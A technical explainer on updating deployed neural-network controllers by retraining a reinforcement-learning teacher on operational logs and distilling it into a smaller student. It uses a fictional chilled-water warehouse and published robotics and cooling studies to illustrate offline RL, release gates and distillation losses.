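# Updating deployed controllers by retraining a reinforcement-learning teacher and distilling it

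## How the update loop works and the terms it needs

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine or process and sets the parts that act on it, such as valves, motors and heaters. Many controllers follow a fixed formula that an engineer tunes when the plant opens. Others are neural networks, which operators can keep improving with data from service. One method repeats a loop in which engineers retrain a large network, the teacher, on records of how the plant has run, then train a smaller network, the student, to copy it. If the student passes its tests, it replaces the version in service. Few published systems run this whole loop. Most of the evidence comes from studies of one or two steps, much of it in simulation.

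### States, actions, rewards and values

This section uses a fictional food warehouse, with invented figures, to illustrate the terms. The warehouse keeps its goods cool with chilled water, and a small neural network sets the water valve once a minute. Once a month, the operators use the plant's logs to prepare an update to the network.

The state is the set of measurements available when the controller acts: air temperature, water temperature, outdoor temperature and the current valve opening. The action is the new valve opening, from 0 to 100%. The reward is a number that scores the previous minute, here by subtracting points for energy used and for air that is too warm. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and in the warehouse the network is the policy.

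A good action now may cost energy and pay off an hour later, so a single reward is a poor guide. What matters is value, the total reward a policy can expect to collect from a given state onward. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of the statistical problems, write the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \mid \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi\right]$$

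where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks the weight of later rewards. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives the warehouse about 100 minutes. A critic is a learned model that estimates such values.

Real cooling systems can be described in the same terms. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two sites where the state was 50 sensor readings, the action was 12 equipment settings every five minutes, and the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that is even closer to the warehouse. It computes a chilled-water valve opening for each air unit every five minutes. Its reward gives no bonus for using less energy than the target, because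 with such a bonus a closed valve would earn reward while the rooms grew hot.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects more reward by comparing the results of different actions and making the better ones more likely. Some of those actions must be exploratory, meaning that the controller takes them to gather information about their results. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, using data that pair each state with the expert's action, and needs no reward. Distillation is imitation learning in which the expert is another network.

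### One round of the loop

Round $k$ starts with a student $\pi_k$ in service, the deployed policy.

1. The deployed policy runs the plant while the operators log operational data $D_k$: observations, actions, outcomes and any occasion when staff stepped in. A 30-day month at the warehouse yields 43,200 valve settings.
2. Away from the plant, engineers retrain the teacher by reinforcement learning on these logs and, if they have them, on older ones. The result is $\eta_k$.
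3. They distil the teacher. It computes an action, or a probability for each action, in a large set of states, and a small network learns to give the same outputs. This new student is the candidate, $\hat{\pi}_{k+1}$.
4. The candidate faces a gate, a test it must pass before it can replace the deployed policy. It may run in a simulator, or in shadow mode, where it computes actions from live measurements and the plant ignores them.
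5. If the candidate passes, the operators release it and $\pi_{k+1} = \hat{\pi}_{k+1}$. If it fails, they keep the old version and $\pi_{k+1} = \pi_k$. Keeping or restoring the earlier version is a rollback.
6. After a release the operators monitor the plant. Should the new policy look unsafe, a simpler and trusted fallback controller takes over. The new month's logs become $D_{k+1}$.

The letters $\pi$ for the fast policy and $\eta$ for the slow one come from Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*. So does $d_\pi$, the distribution of states that a policy visits when it runs:

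$$d_{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\left[p_0(s) + \gamma\, p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \cdots\right]$$

with $p_t(s)$ the probability that the plant is in state $s$ at step $t$ when $\pi$ runs it. The warehouse logs are a sample from $d_{\pi_k}$. The teacher's own distribution, $d_{\eta_k}$, describes what would happen if the teacher ran the valve, which in service it never does.

Ali and colleagues have built much of this cycle to run nightly. At 02:00 a learner on the hotel's own computer makes up to 10,000 training updates from recorded data. An evaluator scores the candidate on Sundays held back from training, and the software replaces the old file with the new one between two decisions. Rolling back means copying the old file back. Their system has no separate teacher, because the network that learns has the same form as the one that acts. Both generations of the controller have run only in shadow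 mode, so neither has moved a valve.

### Why use two networks

The simplest reason to train a second network is that the first is too large for the hardware it must run on. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues, 2025), from the telecoms firm Ericsson, studies link adaptation, the choice of how densely to pack data into a mobile signal as reception changes. The radio hardware typically allows less than ten microseconds for each choice and often has only a few tens of kilobytes of memory for the model. The teacher had about 105,000 parameters and the smallest student about 3,500. In a simulator, that student's data throughput stayed within 1% of the teacher's in all three test scenarios, although its block error rate was up to 6.5% higher in relative terms. A network of the same small size trained directly by reinforcement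 learning fell short by roughly 10%, 12% and 25%, so the small network could represent a good policy that it did not learn without the teacher.

Learning also takes more computing than acting. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, warns in its documentation that a typical controller board lacks the memory and processing power to run the learning algorithm. In the setup it describes, the board only runs the policy, while a desktop computer learns from the data the board sends and returns new parameters.

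Testing is another reason to keep learning away from the live controller. Engineers can test a network with fixed weights and know that the same network will run tomorrow. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) points out that safe-learning methods often give no guarantee in practice when they use neural networks, so each new policy needs validation before deployment. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, goes through 100,000 to a million policies while learning common benchmarks. The paper's own method learned simulated robot tasks with 5 to 10 policies, collecting 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data with each. A warehouse controller that changed every minute would produce over half a million policies a year, compared with twelve if it were updated monthly. However, using so few policies requires more data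 from each one, and the warehouse would need more than two months to collect even 100,000 steps.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the usual situation, in which there is no good simulator and all exploration has to happen on the real system. Khosravi and colleagues note that exploring across a live radio network may harm its performance. A frozen student avoids this risk because it does not explore, but its logs contain little about actions it never takes.

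Testing and exploration are reasons to separate learning from acting, but engineers can do that by training a copy of the same network offline. They need distillation only when the controller lacks the time or memory to run the teacher. In the hotel system, a policy has five minutes to compute an action and takes 6.3 milliseconds, so a smaller student would add little. The same would be true of the warehouse unless its controller board were very small or its teacher very slow.

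### Learning live, or distilling once

Learning on the live plant can work. Luo and colleagues retrained their value model every day on all the data so far and let the controller explore on real chillers, with safety checks in the building management system as a backup. Energy use was about 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other than with the heuristic controllers of Trane, the equipment company that took part. This is rare evidence from controllers in service, but it supports frequent retraining, not distillation. At every step their controller sampled 100,000 possible actions and scored those that met its constraints, which is feasible every five minutes but not every ten microseconds.

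At the other extreme, engineers can distil once and leave the student unchanged, as Khosravi and colleagues did. Whether that is enough depends on how much the controlled system changes. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement-learning driver that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It learned entirely in simulation and could stay fixed when it raced because the game's physics do not change. In buildings, equipment wears and occupancy shifts. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) describes a controller that its developers retrained weekly for this reason. It performed well after a couple of weeks of data and kept improving. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) applies the same cycle at larger scale in robotics. Data from a fleet of robots improve a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that turns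 camera images and an instruction into actions, and the improved model is redeployed to collect more data.

### Where the method comes from

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied distillation, already used in image and speech recognition, to reinforcement learning. The researchers had teacher networks play Atari video games they had already learned, recorded each screen with the teacher's estimate of each action's value, and trained smaller networks on the recordings. Students with a fifteenth of the parameters matched the teachers' average score over ten games, but results varied widely between games. On Seaquest the student scored 64% more than its teacher, and on Space Invaders it got about half its teacher's score. The researchers suggested that a network needs extra capacity while it learns because it has to represent a series of policies, and that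 the final policy alone needs far less.

They also tried distilling a teacher that was still learning. The student received a new version of the teacher only when the teacher beat its own best score, and the student's results varied much less than the teacher's. Sun and Fazli (2019), in *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later trained teacher and student simultaneously and cut distillation time by half or more. In both cases, improvements pass only from teacher to student.

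*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes expert iteration, in which the apprentice also improves the expert, and tests it on the board game Hex. The expert is a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations before each move, and the apprentice is a network that picks a move immediately. In each iteration, the apprentice plays games against itself, the expert finds better moves for positions from those games, and a new apprentice trains on those moves. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. The final search program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 search iterations per move.

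The expert's lead over the current apprentice limits how much each round of such a loop can gain, and the accuracy of the copying determines how much of that gain the new apprentice keeps. Both limits also apply to controllers. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, an independent version of the same idea, also had an early form of gate, in which a new expert replaced the current one only if it won against it. Anthony and colleagues left this test out because it would have taken too much computation relative to their training and they found no need for it. A bad apprentice at Hex only loses games, so their experience is weak evidence about whether a plant can do without a gate.

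Dual policy iteration is the general theory of such pairs. Sun and colleagues alternate between improving a slow policy near the current fast one and moving the fast one towards it. If both steps succeed, the expected cost $J$ changes by at most

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \le \frac{\beta\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{|\mathbb{A}_k(\pi_{k+1})|}{1-\gamma} - \Delta_k$$

and a negative change is an improvement. $\Delta_k$ is the slow policy's lead over the fast one. $\mathbb{A}_k$ measures what the new fast policy gains over the slow policy's actions, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. In the first term, $\beta$ limits how far one update may move the fast policy and $\varepsilon$ is the largest one-step difference in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that term carries a factor of 10,000, so the formula promises progress only for small updates. It also assumes a fast policy rich enough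 to represent the slow one. A student thirty times smaller may not be, and the middle term can then turn into a loss.

Expert iteration is still used, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on it for language models. Its experts improve by search, which in Hex uses the exact rules of the game, but a teacher that learns from plant logs has no exact model of the plant to search with.

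### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the controller meets in operation. It has three causes in the update loop.

The teacher and the student visit different states. If the teacher generates the training data, the states come from its distribution, $d_{\eta_k}$, but the candidate student will visit states from its own, $d_{\hat{\pi}_{k+1}}$. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, found that this led to compounding error in simulated robot air hockey. A student's small mistake leads to a position that is rare in the teacher's games, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. To address this, they used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher labels states that the student itself has reached. They let each type of student play 20,000 episodes,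 had the frozen teacher label every step, and trained new students on these together with 20,000 teacher episodes. This procedure is a single round of DAgger.

The plant can also change. At the warehouse, a heat exchanger might clog, or a new loading door might let in warm air. The same policy then leads to different states, and the same valve opening cools less than it did in the logs. A perfect copy of the teacher would have this problem too, because the teacher learned from the old plant.

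Finally, the update itself causes a shift, because the logs come from $d_{\pi_k}$ and releasing $\pi_{k+1}$ changes which states occur. Suppose the old warehouse policy never opened the valve past 60% and the candidate opens it to 90% on hot afternoons. The logs contain no data on what happens above 60%, so the teacher's estimate for those afternoons is a guess. Matsushima and colleagues limit the problem by keeping each new policy close to the one that collected the data, and Ali and colleagues penalise a nightly candidate for departing from the deployed policy's actions. Both restrictions also limit how much a policy can improve in one round.

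## Retraining the teacher on operational data

At the end of a month, the warehouse's engineers have a log of what the deployed policy did and what followed. They want a teacher that outperforms that policy, but the log holds little direct evidence of which actions would have been better.

### What the logs contain and lack

Because the deployed student does not explore, its monthly records rarely show different actions taken in similar conditions. Most of the variation in actions comes from earlier versions of the policy and from staff who overrode the valve.

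A competent controller also leaves few records of failure. *Learning While Deploying*, the robot-fleet project from the previous section, began with 652.5 hours of recorded robot work. Human demonstrations supplied 336.6 hours, and earlier policies supplied 128 hours, including 39.2 hours of failed runs. Failures made up about 8% of the data from those two sources. They reached 35% of the full dataset because operators spent another 187.9 hours deliberately steering robots into mistakes and awkward situations. Operators can't deliberately push the controller of a warehouse full of food into failure in the same way.

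Rewards can also be sparse. The robots earned 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, so a five-minute task at 30 actions a second has a single reward for 9,000 actions. The company announcement Physical Intelligence's $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025) describes a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. Working out which action caused a failure is called the credit assignment problem. It is easier in the warehouse, where performance is scored every minute.

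Records of human interventions are useful but can mislead the teacher. Staff open the valve by hand when something already looks wrong, such as a loading door jammed open. If the log has no door sensor data, large valve openings will seem to be associated with warm air, and the teacher may learn to avoid them. Faulty sensors and deliberate tampering can also put false records in the logs, and the teacher will learn from them as if they were true.

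Training the teacher to imitate the logged operational data would be simple, but Physical Intelligence points out that a policy that copies its own past behaviour keeps making the same mistakes. The training method therefore needs a way to distinguish the good actions in the log from the bad.

### Why ordinary Q-learning overrates untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, with no chance to try anything new. Many of its methods learn a critic $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Ordinary Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

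$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which assumes that the controller will take the best available action next. The trouble comes from the maximum, because it ranges over every action, including those that the deployed policy never took.

Suppose $s'$ is a hot afternoon at the warehouse and the valve has four possible settings. The values are negative because the reward only subtracts points.

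| Valve opening | In the logs? | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | −12 | −12 |
| 50% | yes | −10 | −10 |
| 60% | yes | −8 | −8 |
| 90% | no | −14 | −2 |

In the logs, each extra 10% of opening improved the value by 2 points, and the critic has extrapolated that trend to 90%. Its estimate of −2 there is too high, because so much water wastes pumping energy, but the maximum selects it. With a reward of −0.1 for the minute before and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the earlier state becomes −2.08, whereas the best setting in the table would give −8.02. That inflated value then enters the target for the state before it. An error of 6 points on the hot afternoon still adds about 2.2 points to the value of a state 100 minutes earlier.

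This can happen even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two untried actions have the same true value, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 4 points too high or 4 points too low with equal chance. At least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the larger estimate is 2 points too high on average. A controller learning on the live plant would try the 90% valve opening, record the poor result and correct its estimate. A teacher trained offline can't try the opening, so the error remains and the teacher learns to open the valve to 90%.

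A similar mismatch can arise even when learning continues during operation. Lin (2026), in *Online Policy Improvement via Reliable Critics and Deployment-Aligned Data*, traces overestimation in one family of methods to a planner that collects the data while the critic evaluates a different policy. The remedy there is to hold the policy closer to the planner's behaviour. (The same thesis covers Probe, Learn, Distill, which trains small residual specialists and distils their data into a large model.)

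### How implicit Q-learning avoids the problem

Most offline methods either keep the policy near the logged actions or push down the critic's values for unfamiliar ones. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, instead never ask the critic about an action outside the data. They replace the maximum with a second network, $V(s)$, which estimates how good the better logged actions are in state $s$. They train it with the expectile loss

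$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right| u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $D$ is the log and $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. If a logged action is better than $V(s)$, its squared error has weight $\tau$. If it is worse, the weight is $1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ both sides count equally and $V(s)$ settles at the average. A higher $\tau$ pulls it towards the best logged action.

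For the hot afternoon, assume that the three logged openings are equally common. With $\tau = 0.7$, $V$ settles where the weighted errors balance:

$$0.7(-8 - V) + 0.3(-10 - V) + 0.3(-12 - V) = 0$$

which gives $V \approx -9.38$. At $\tau = 0.9$ the answer is −8.55, and at 0.99 it is −8.06. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, an expectile of a bounded quantity approaches its largest possible value, here −8. The invented figure of −2 never enters the calculation. The value 0.7 is still a common choice: *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), on offline learning, calls it typical, and the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses it as the default.

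The critic then learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over chance events such as changes in the weather. Applying the expectile loss directly to the critic would overvalue actions that were followed by good luck. For example, if a cloud covered the sun just after the valve went to 40%, the next hour would look excellent, and an upper expectile would overestimate the value of that valve setting. With two networks, the expectile applies only to the choice of action.

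The last step uses the values to train a new policy, which imitates the logged actions, each weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. The difference $Q - V$ is the action's advantage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With $\beta = 0$ the policy copies the log. With $\beta = 1$ and the figures above, the 60% opening gets 87% of the weight, the 50% opening gets 12% and the 40% opening gets under 2%.

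A policy trained this way can outperform every run in the log because it can combine a good morning from one day with a good afternoon from another. On simulated mazes that require such combinations, Kostrikov and colleagues' method clearly outperformed earlier offline methods. But the method needs variety in the logged actions. If the deployed policy always chose 50% on hot afternoons, then $V$ equals $Q$ for that action, the advantage is zero, and the teacher learns to choose 50%. This is a reason to keep the warehouse's logs from older policies, or to let the student vary its actions slightly where that is safe. The critic's value estimates are also weak evidence that the new teacher is better. Estimating a policy's value from another policy's logs, known as off-policy evaluation, requires separate methods.

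### A fleet of 16 robots

*Learning While Deploying* adapts implicit Q-learning to a fleet of 16 dual-arm AGIBOT robots. The robots shared one policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking and correcting grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, and each took three to five minutes.

The main change is to the value network. Fleet data include successes, failures and rescues by people, so similar situations can end very differently, and a single value estimate averages a rare but repeatable success with the other outcomes. The researchers had the network predict a distribution over 201 possible values instead. They replaced the expectile with a quantile, the value below which a share $\tau$ of the distribution lies. They also lowered $\tau$ wherever the distribution was spread out, to make the critic's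 estimates less optimistic for states it could not evaluate well.

Training began offline on the 652.5 hours of old data. Then the robots worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data, including interventions. A central computer drew roughly half of each training batch from the old data and half from the new, and sent the updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps. In a profiled run, a new version typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot, which loaded it between tasks.

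The table gives average scores on real robots. Supervised fine-tuning is the starting policy, trained only on demonstrations. In HG-DAgger, people take over when the robot goes wrong and the policy learns by imitation. RECAP is the method from Physical Intelligence described below.

| Method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
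| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| *Learning While Deploying*, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| *Learning While Deploying*, both stages | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 95% average combines success rates on grocery runs with partial-credit scores on the long tasks. Human evaluators scored the long tasks step by step and gave half a point for a step with a minor flaw or one retry. RECAP and the full method also trained on different data. RECAP received two batches of about 60 robot-hours where the full method received one, but it did not train on the 316 hours of older runs and deliberate failures.

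A test within the project better isolates the effect of the value network. When the researchers restored the ordinary expectile loss and changed nothing else, the final average fell from 0.95 to 0.88, the same score the offline stage reached with the distributional network. On these tasks, the choice of value network therefore mattered about as much as the four hours of new experience.

In this system, the same large model learns and runs the robots, and only the critic and value network stay on the central computer. Because there is no separate teacher, the system covers data collection, retraining and redeployment, but not distillation. Its published algorithm deploys each new version without a release check, and the researchers list the lack of explicit safety modelling as a limitation.

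### Learning from runs and corrections: RECAP

$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) uses a simpler critic and a different way of turning the critic's estimates into a policy. Its method, RECAP, also improves a single VLA without a separate teacher.

People label each run as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point and a failed run ends with a large penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps left until the task is done. The value network learns to predict this value from how past runs ended. An action has a high advantage if it leaves the robot closer to finishing than the network had predicted.

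The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad. Each action has the text label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. In operation, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces actions like those that had this label in training. Like implicit Q-learning, this method does not evaluate the critic on actions absent from the data.

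Human corrections always get the positive label, which assumes that the operator was right. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts a run, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections cannot teach fine points such as speed. They rely on corrections for large mistakes and on the robot's own runs for the rest. Singh and Tokekar (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, use corrections to learn when the robot needs help and in which directions to adjust its movement, then let reinforcement learning find the adjustment instead of copying the operator's action. On three precision tasks with a real robot, average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

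RECAP's longest test had two rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 runs on four robots and no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and throughput, measured in successful folds per hour, rose by 50% over both rounds. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with interventions. The success rate improved in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first and was double its starting level after the second. The first box-assembly update would therefore have passed a deployment check on success rate but failed one on throughput.

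Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and a more varied laundry task. In another test, a policy that often folded a shirt with its collar facing down reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 runs. Amin and colleagues also trained on the same laundry data using the weighted imitation from implicit Q-learning. The resulting policy had a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower.

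Other groups have had smaller gains from RECAP. In the AGIBOT comparison, it raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85 but did not improve shoe packing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, ran one round of RECAP on a phone-packaging task. Success fell from 79.2% to 75.0%, a difference of five runs in 120, which could easily be chance. Both groups built their own versions of the method, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap.

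### Correcting a simulator instead

A simulator with accurate physics can predict what happens when the warehouse's valve opens to 90%, which none of these methods can do. Engineers can use the logs to correct the simulator and then retrain the teacher inside it, where the teacher can try any action.

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, did this for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Simulators tend to be poor at modelling motors, which have friction that varies with load and limits on their force. The researchers recorded 6.5 minutes of walking and replayed the recorded commands in the simulator. They then trained a small network $\mu$ to adjust each command so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had:

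$$\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| f(s,a) - f_{\text{sim}}(s,\, a + \mu(o)) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $f$ is the real robot's next state, $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's, and $o$ is a short history of each joint's speed and position error. The rest of the simulator is unchanged.

The replay must start from the right state, or the network will learn to correct errors in the starting state instead of errors in the motor model. Finding that state was the hardest part, because in this simulator raising the robot's body by 2 millimetres cuts the force on its feet by about half, and the robot has no sensor for its absolute height. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer from joint and motion sensors how the simulated feet must press into the ground.

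They froze the correction and trained new policies for running, pushing and jumping. On the real robot, the running policy used 20% less motor torque at similar speeds than one trained in the uncorrected simulator, and the error in the force the robot applied fell by 43%. When commanded to run at 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds. A jumping policy trained for extra height without the correction failed on landing, which fits the suspicion that it had learned to exploit faults in the simulated motors. The uncorrected policies were a serious baseline because they had trained with randomly varied robot parameters, a common defence against simulator error.

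A few minutes of walking data were enough to improve running and jumping because all three use the same motors and the simulator already modeled the mechanics well. At the warehouse, logs of openings up to 60% could correct a simulated pump, and the correction would extend to 90% through the laws of fluid flow. It would not account for causes that the simulator leaves out, such as frost on the coils.

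Engineers can also use logs to choose which situations to simulate. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to find the earliest mistake in each failed robot run. It rebuilt that scene in a simulator, varied it, and retrained the policy there, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The policy then went back on the robot to collect new failures. On four real tasks, it succeeded in 93.75% of runs in familiar conditions and 90.0% in unfamiliar ones, where it beat imitation training with a matched budget of targeted demonstrations by 18.75 percentage points.

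### How much old data to keep

A change of policy is one of two ways that logs go out of date. An old record of what a 50% opening did in a given state remains accurate whoever chose the opening, so implicit Q-learning can keep using such records. RECAP's value network is more affected because it learns from how whole runs ended, which depended on the policy that finished them.

When the plant changes, its old logs no longer describe how it behaves. Suppose a 50% opening used to cool the air by 1.0 degree in ten minutes, but a clogged heat exchanger has cut this to 0.6. If the teacher trains on twelve months of old logs and one month of new ones, with every month weighted equally, it learns an average of 0.97 degrees. If half of each training batch comes from the new month, it learns 0.8. Training on the new month alone gives the correct 0.6, but if that month was January, the teacher has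 no data from hot afternoons and perhaps none from failures. One solution is to add a measurement that reveals the change, such as the temperature drop across the exchanger, so that the network can distinguish the old plant from the new one.

Current robot systems differ in how they combine old and new data. Amin and colleagues keep all of it, and in each round they restart from the same pretrained model instead of the latest policy because they found that this helps avoid drift. *Learning While Deploying* also keeps all the data but samples equal amounts of old and new. By the end of its four hours, an hour of new data therefore had about eleven times the weight of an hour of old data. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes a mixture of demonstrations, past interventions and current runs. Yu and colleagues keep the original real demonstrations in training so that the policy does not forget what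 it could already do.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* trains the policy only on a rolling window of successful runs, and uses recent failures to choose which parts of those runs the policy practises most. The researchers varied how quickly these priorities faded in a phone-packaging test with 16 robots. Success was 86.7% at the middle setting, 70.8% when priorities faded faster and 82.5% when they faded more slowly. A middle setting also worked best for update frequency, with 86.7% success when the policy was updated every 500 training steps, 80.0% at every 1,500 and 75.0% at every 100. The drops to 70.8% and 75.0% are too large to dismiss as noise, but 82.5% is only five runs in 120 below the best result.

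The amount of new data also matters. With 96 robots, performance on phone packaging rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, but with eight, the policy ended up worse than it started on both that task and stool assembly. The researchers suggest that a small fleet records too few kinds of success to match its failures. A single warehouse is like a fleet of one, which is a reason to keep more of its past data. However, all of these experiments concern data from changing policies and do not measure the effect of changing the equipment.

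### Keeping the teacher near existing practice

Engineers can also limit how far the new teacher may depart from what the plant does now. Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, propose this for organisations that are wary of unfamiliar behaviour, and for a gentle change of policy when conditions have shifted. Their "teacher" is the existing policy, which here is the deployed policy $\pi_k$, and their "student" is the policy being trained, here the new teacher $\eta$. In this report's terms, they solve

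$$\min_{\eta}\; J(\eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \eta) \le \delta$$

where $J$ is expected cost and $\delta$ is the permitted distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. In a single state it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \eta) = \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\eta(a \mid s)}$$

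and the practical version of the method averages this over the states in a run.

If the deployed policy opens the valve to 50% nine times in ten and to 60% otherwise, the KL divergence is 0.12 for a teacher that chooses 60% three times in ten and 0.37 for one that chooses each setting half the time. A limit of $\delta = 0.2$ therefore allows only the first teacher. To enforce the limit, the algorithm adds a penalty $\lambda(D_{\text{KL}} - \delta)$ to the cost and raises $\lambda$ while the divergence exceeds $\delta$. Nazari and colleagues prove that this method converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions.

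The order of the two policies determines whether the teacher can try new actions. As written above, the limit allows a 90% opening that the deployed policy never uses, provided that the teacher does not abandon the usual openings. The reversed order forbids any action that the deployed policy never takes. Nazari and colleagues mostly use the permissive order, which suits them because they train by simulation and can see what a new action does. For a teacher that learns only from logs, the reversed order is safer because it rules out the actions that the critic is likely to overrate.

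A strict limit in every state can also block a change needed in only a few states. The researchers therefore let the new policy disagree completely in a set percentage of the states it visits. They tested all this only in grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, so it remains unproven on physical plants. The fleet and RECAP methods use related restraints. In *Learning While Deploying*, for example, the policy stays tied to the original imitation-trained model throughout.

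Choosing the anchor is hardest when the plant has changed. When the exchanger is clogged, the warehouse needs larger openings than before, but a tight limit holds the teacher to the old ones. A loose limit lets it adapt, but on hot afternoons it would rely on estimates for openings that the logs barely cover.

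## Distilling the retrained teacher into the deployed network

To distil the retrained teacher, the warehouse's engineers must choose the states in which the student copies it and a measure of how close the copy is. Both choices affect what the student learns.

### Three distillation losses

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. If both networks output a single valve opening, the simplest loss is the squared action error, averaged over the chosen states:

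$$L_{\text{sq}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,\| a_\eta(s) - a_\pi(s) \|^2\right]$$

where $a_\eta(s)$ is the teacher's action and $a_\pi(s)$ the student's. If the networks output probabilities, engineers can use the KL divergence from the previous section in either order:

$$L_{\text{fwd}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \eta(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\eta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad L_{\text{rev}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\eta(a \mid s)}\right]$$

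Forward KL is large when the student rarely takes an action that the teacher often takes, while reverse KL is large when the student takes actions that the teacher avoids. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too small to do so.

Suppose the teacher chooses between openings of 40% and 80%, and can infer from the past hour's temperatures whether a loading door is open. With the door open, it chooses 80% 99 times out of 100. With the door closed, it chooses each opening half the time. The two situations are equally common. The student is too small to distinguish them, so it must use one rule for both.

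The student minimizes forward KL by averaging the teacher's probabilities, so it chooses 80% with probability $(0.99 + 0.5)/2 = 0.745$. It minimizes reverse KL by averaging the teacher's log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are 4.6 and 0. Their average of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.909. Under squared error, a student with a single output learns to output the teacher's average opening, 69.8%.

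| Policy | Chooses 40% | Chooses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, door open | 1% | 99% |
| Teacher, door closed | 50% | 50% |
| Student, forward KL | 25.5% | 74.5% |
| Student, reverse KL | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Student, squared error | never | never (always opens to 69.8%) |

With the door open, the forward-KL student cools too little about one minute in four. The reverse-KL student does so about one minute in eleven, but with the door closed it seldom uses the smaller opening and wastes pumping energy. The squared-error student always uses an opening that the teacher never uses. That compromise may be harmless for a valve, but if a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, averaging the two paths would steer it into the obstacle.

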